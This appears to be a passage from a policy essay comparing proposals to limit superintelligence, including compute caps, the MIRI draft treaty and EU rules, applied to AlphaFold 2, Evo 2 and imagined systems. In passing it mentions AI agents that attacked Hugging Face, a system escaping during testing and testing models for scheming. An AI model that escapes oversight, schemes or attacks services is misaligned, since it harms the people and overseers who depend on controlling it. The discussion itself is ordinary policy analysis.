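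A few days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, along with the channel for reporting AI incidents. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Given the different names, the two governments have probably not agreed on what a ban would cover.

### Limits on training

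Aguirre avoids the problem of definition by proposing a cap on computing power. Nobody could use more than 10^27 FLOP to train a model, or run one at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Below the cap, he would regulate systems more strictly the more of the triple intersection's properties they had. The countries that make advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the chips would transmit data on how people were using them. The agency's limits would be legally binding in every member country, and it could lower them as training methods improved.

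He expects specialised systems to fit easily under the cap, and AlphaFold 2 does. The 128 Google processor cores that trained it could have done at most about 7 × 10^21 operations in eleven days, less than a hundred-thousandth of the limit. But the cap is also far above what most general models have needed, so at first it would do little to limit systems like today's chatbots and agents. Its value would depend on how soon the agency lowered it.

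*A Narrow Path*, which Miotti and three co-authors published in 2024, adds rules about what AI systems may do. It aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while countries build institutions that could manage more powerful AI. It would limit how generally capable systems can become and ban AI that improves other AI or can break out of its environment. It would also ban "unbounded" AI, which roughly means AI whose developers cannot show in advance what it will and will not be able to do.

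The ban on unbounded systems turns Yampolskiy's argument about testing into a rule. AlphaFold and a flight scheduler would pass easily. A strict regulator might decide that no large language model could pass, because developers still discover new abilities in their models after training, while a lenient one might accept a few tests as enough. The rule fits the danger better than a compute cap does, but two honest inspectors could disagree about the same chatbot.

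The most detailed treaty text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They define superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the draft relies mainly on training limits and treats any unauthorised training above them as an attempt to build a superintelligence.

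| Training computation | What the draft agreement requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Nothing |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance reporting, monitoring, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, unless the agreement's technical body grants an exemption |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited, with the same exception |

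These limits are a thousand times stricter than Aguirre's. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so its developers could not train it again under the agreement. Scher and his colleagues compare this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made countries scrap warships they already had. People could keep using existing models, partly because nobody could recall those already published.

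The draft also limits the chips anyone may keep outside monitored facilities to the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If they ran efficiently, they could do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, which would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but take two years to reach 10^24. Someone could therefore break the approval rule in secret, but would find it impractical to train a prohibited model.

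Countries would have 120 days to move larger groups of chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. According to the plan, intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with around 10,000 such chips, but groups of fewer than 100 might be very hard to find. The plan would also rely on sales records, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

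Better training methods would gradually make any fixed limit on computation too generous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, training that takes 10^24 FLOP today could be done with 10^22 in a little over four years, without permission. The draft therefore restricts research into better methods as well. This is its most drastic feature, and Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about it. They expect it to be enforced partly through interviews with researchers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

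The draft is meant to leave useful specialised AI alone. Its technical body could exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and other activities it judged safe, even if they exceeded the prohibited level. But the United States and China could each veto the body's decisions, so an exemption for a large cancer model might depend on relations between the two governments.

Scher and his colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in controlling AI and had agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. They would also want strong protection against misuse and a single, globally monitored project. These conditions are more specific than those in the Statement on Superintelligence, though Yudkowsky and Soares's objection about the first critical try could still be raised against a record built with weaker systems. Scher and his colleagues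 accept that their plan gives up some benefits and could help authoritarian governments, and that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

It may already be late for a plan of this kind. Scher and colleagues warn that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because limits on training don't affect models that already exist. The draft also allows prompting and other methods that leave the weights unchanged. If governments adopted it now, people could still turn the general models of 2026 into agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. Preventing that would take limits on how people run models, which Scher and colleagues consider more invasive.

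### Rules based on dangerous abilities

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take a different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think general intelligence is too vague an idea to guide policy, and that governments should look for particular dangerous abilities, such as expert knowledge of virology, sophisticated hacking and fully automated AI research. (Their best-known proposal is that countries should deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage such projects.)

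This approach fits the evidence about biological tools better than any distinction between narrow and general AI. It would restrict a small model that could design human viruses but not a large model that forecasts the weather. It would also avoid the problem Dean Ball raises of how to forbid superintelligence without forbidding a useful system that is very good at mathematics.

Scher and his colleagues say they would prefer to limit abilities rather than computation, but that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it. A developer can calculate in advance how much computation the training will use, but can't test the model's abilities until the model exists. A rule based on tests would also take effect too late if, as Yampolskiy fears, the system escaped during the test.

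Governments can combine compute thresholds with tests. The EU uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to decide which developers must test for systemic risk, and then relies on the tests. This is a sensible way to regulate models that people can safely test. For superintelligence, a regulator would also need the power to stop a training run based on its size alone.

### Five systems under the same rules

The table applies the rules to AlphaFold 2, Evo 2 and three imaginary systems: a weather model, a chatbot and a medical adviser. Training the weather model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than training GenCast did, and training the chatbot took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The medical adviser is the same chatbot after a little more training, with instructions that restrict it to medicine.

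| Rule | AlphaFold 2 | Weather model | Evo 2 | Chatbot | Medical adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model | No | No | Probably not | Yes, with systemic risk | Yes, because of the original model |
| SB 53 frontier model | No | No | No | Yes | Probably, because of the original model |
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing duty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
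| Hawley–Blumenthal superintelligence | No | No | No | Arguable | Arguable |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | No | No | No | No |
| Aguirre's cap | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| *A Narrow Path* | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Depends on its abilities | Depends on the chatbot's abilities |
| MIRI draft, for new training | Allowed | Banned unless exempt | Banned unless exempt | Banned unless exempt | Allowed if built on an existing model |

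None of these laws or treaty proposals would restrict AlphaFold 2. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can cite this in response to fears that a ban would end this kind of science, although future protein predictors may be much larger and might be restricted.

The weather model is the clearest case of a system being wrongly included. It could not threaten anyone by itself, yet its developers would need an exemption under the MIRI draft. The EU's guidelines expressly exclude such models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the same fault for larger models, because its threshold applies to any AI system. A weather model above 10^26 FLOP would have to be tested for scheming. The senators could correct this by copying California's requirement that the model also be general.

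Evo 2 is the clearest omission. The EU's test is about language, and the Commission counts computer code as text but does not mention DNA. Evo 2 generates sequences in the four letters of the genetic code, which a lawyer could call a language, but it would still fail the test because it can't do a wide range of distinct tasks. Of the rules that are or have been in force, only the revoked order would have covered it. Urbina's molecule generator was too small to meet any of the compute thresholds.

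Even under the MIRI draft, someone could train Evo 2 without approval on the human viruses that its developers left out, which is the change biologists worry about most. By the same estimate as before, they could train an existing copy on about 40 billion more letters of DNA before reaching 10^22 FLOP. That is over a million genomes the length of a coronavirus's. The draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, so governments need separate rules for dangerous biological tools.

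The medical adviser is harder to judge because, like the airline's booking bot, it has one job but a general model's knowledge. Under the EU's one-third rule, a company could train the chatbot further with 10^26 FLOP, about 45 times the compute used to train Evo 2, without becoming the developer of a new general-purpose model. The original developer would keep its duties but might know little about what the medical company had done. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill handles this better because it covers anyone who substantially modifies the system.

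Exemptions for medicine raise the opposite difficulty. If the MIRI draft's technical body judged a system by its purpose, a company could seek permission to train a huge general model by calling it medical technology. Companies would then have a legal way to pass off general systems as narrow ones, as in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario. The technical body could prevent this by looking at what the model learned from and what it can do outside medicine. Inspectors could check both because the company has to show them its training data.

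None of the thresholds measures agency. A chatbot and an agent built from it take the same computation to train, and Bengio's Scientist AI might take as much. A compute cap would therefore apply equally to a general predictor and a general agent, although the Hawley–Blumenthal definition of superintelligence and Aguirre's triple intersection both require autonomy.

### Choosing the specialised tool where one will do

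Public bodies could act on the distinction without banning anything. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing that has not yet been peer reviewed, Relins and Birks (2026) recommend that the police use a narrow tool whenever one can solve the problem and they have the data, methods and expertise to build it. A force that chose a general system instead would have to record why no narrow tool would do.

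Their reason is that the work of building a narrow tool also makes the tool easier to check. To build face-matching software for a police force, developers have to collect labelled photographs, decide what counts as a correct match and measure how often the software is wrong. They can then compare the error rates for different ethnic groups. A force that asks a chatbot to summarise witness statements can skip all of this. It also has no agreed way to score the summaries, because a summary can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence in it is true.

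Having an officer approve each summary would help less than it seems, because the officer would have to read the statements to notice that an important detail was missing, and the chatbot was supposed to save that work. An officer can check a face-matching tool's result against other information, such as whether the suspect was in the country, without repeating the software's calculation.

Relins and Birks also say that the distinction must follow "the model, not the wrapper". A system built on a general model would count as general even if it offered users only one function, and so would any longer process that used a general model for one of its steps. This rule would settle the case of the medical adviser, and lawmakers elsewhere could adopt it. It would also cover many ordinary products, since companies now put language models into all kinds of software.

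The rule is limited because Relins and Birks expect that in many cases no narrow tool will be available. In those cases, they want the police to pause operational use of general models until researchers have developed ways to evaluate each use. They would rather pause early, because a system is hard to withdraw once staff depend on it and managers have promised savings from it.

A police tool can be unfair even if its purpose is narrow. Relins and Birks acknowledge that face recognition and crime prediction systems have a poor record, though researchers could at least measure many of the faults. Preferring narrow tools is a modest rule that a government could adopt without a treaty or a definition of superintelligence.
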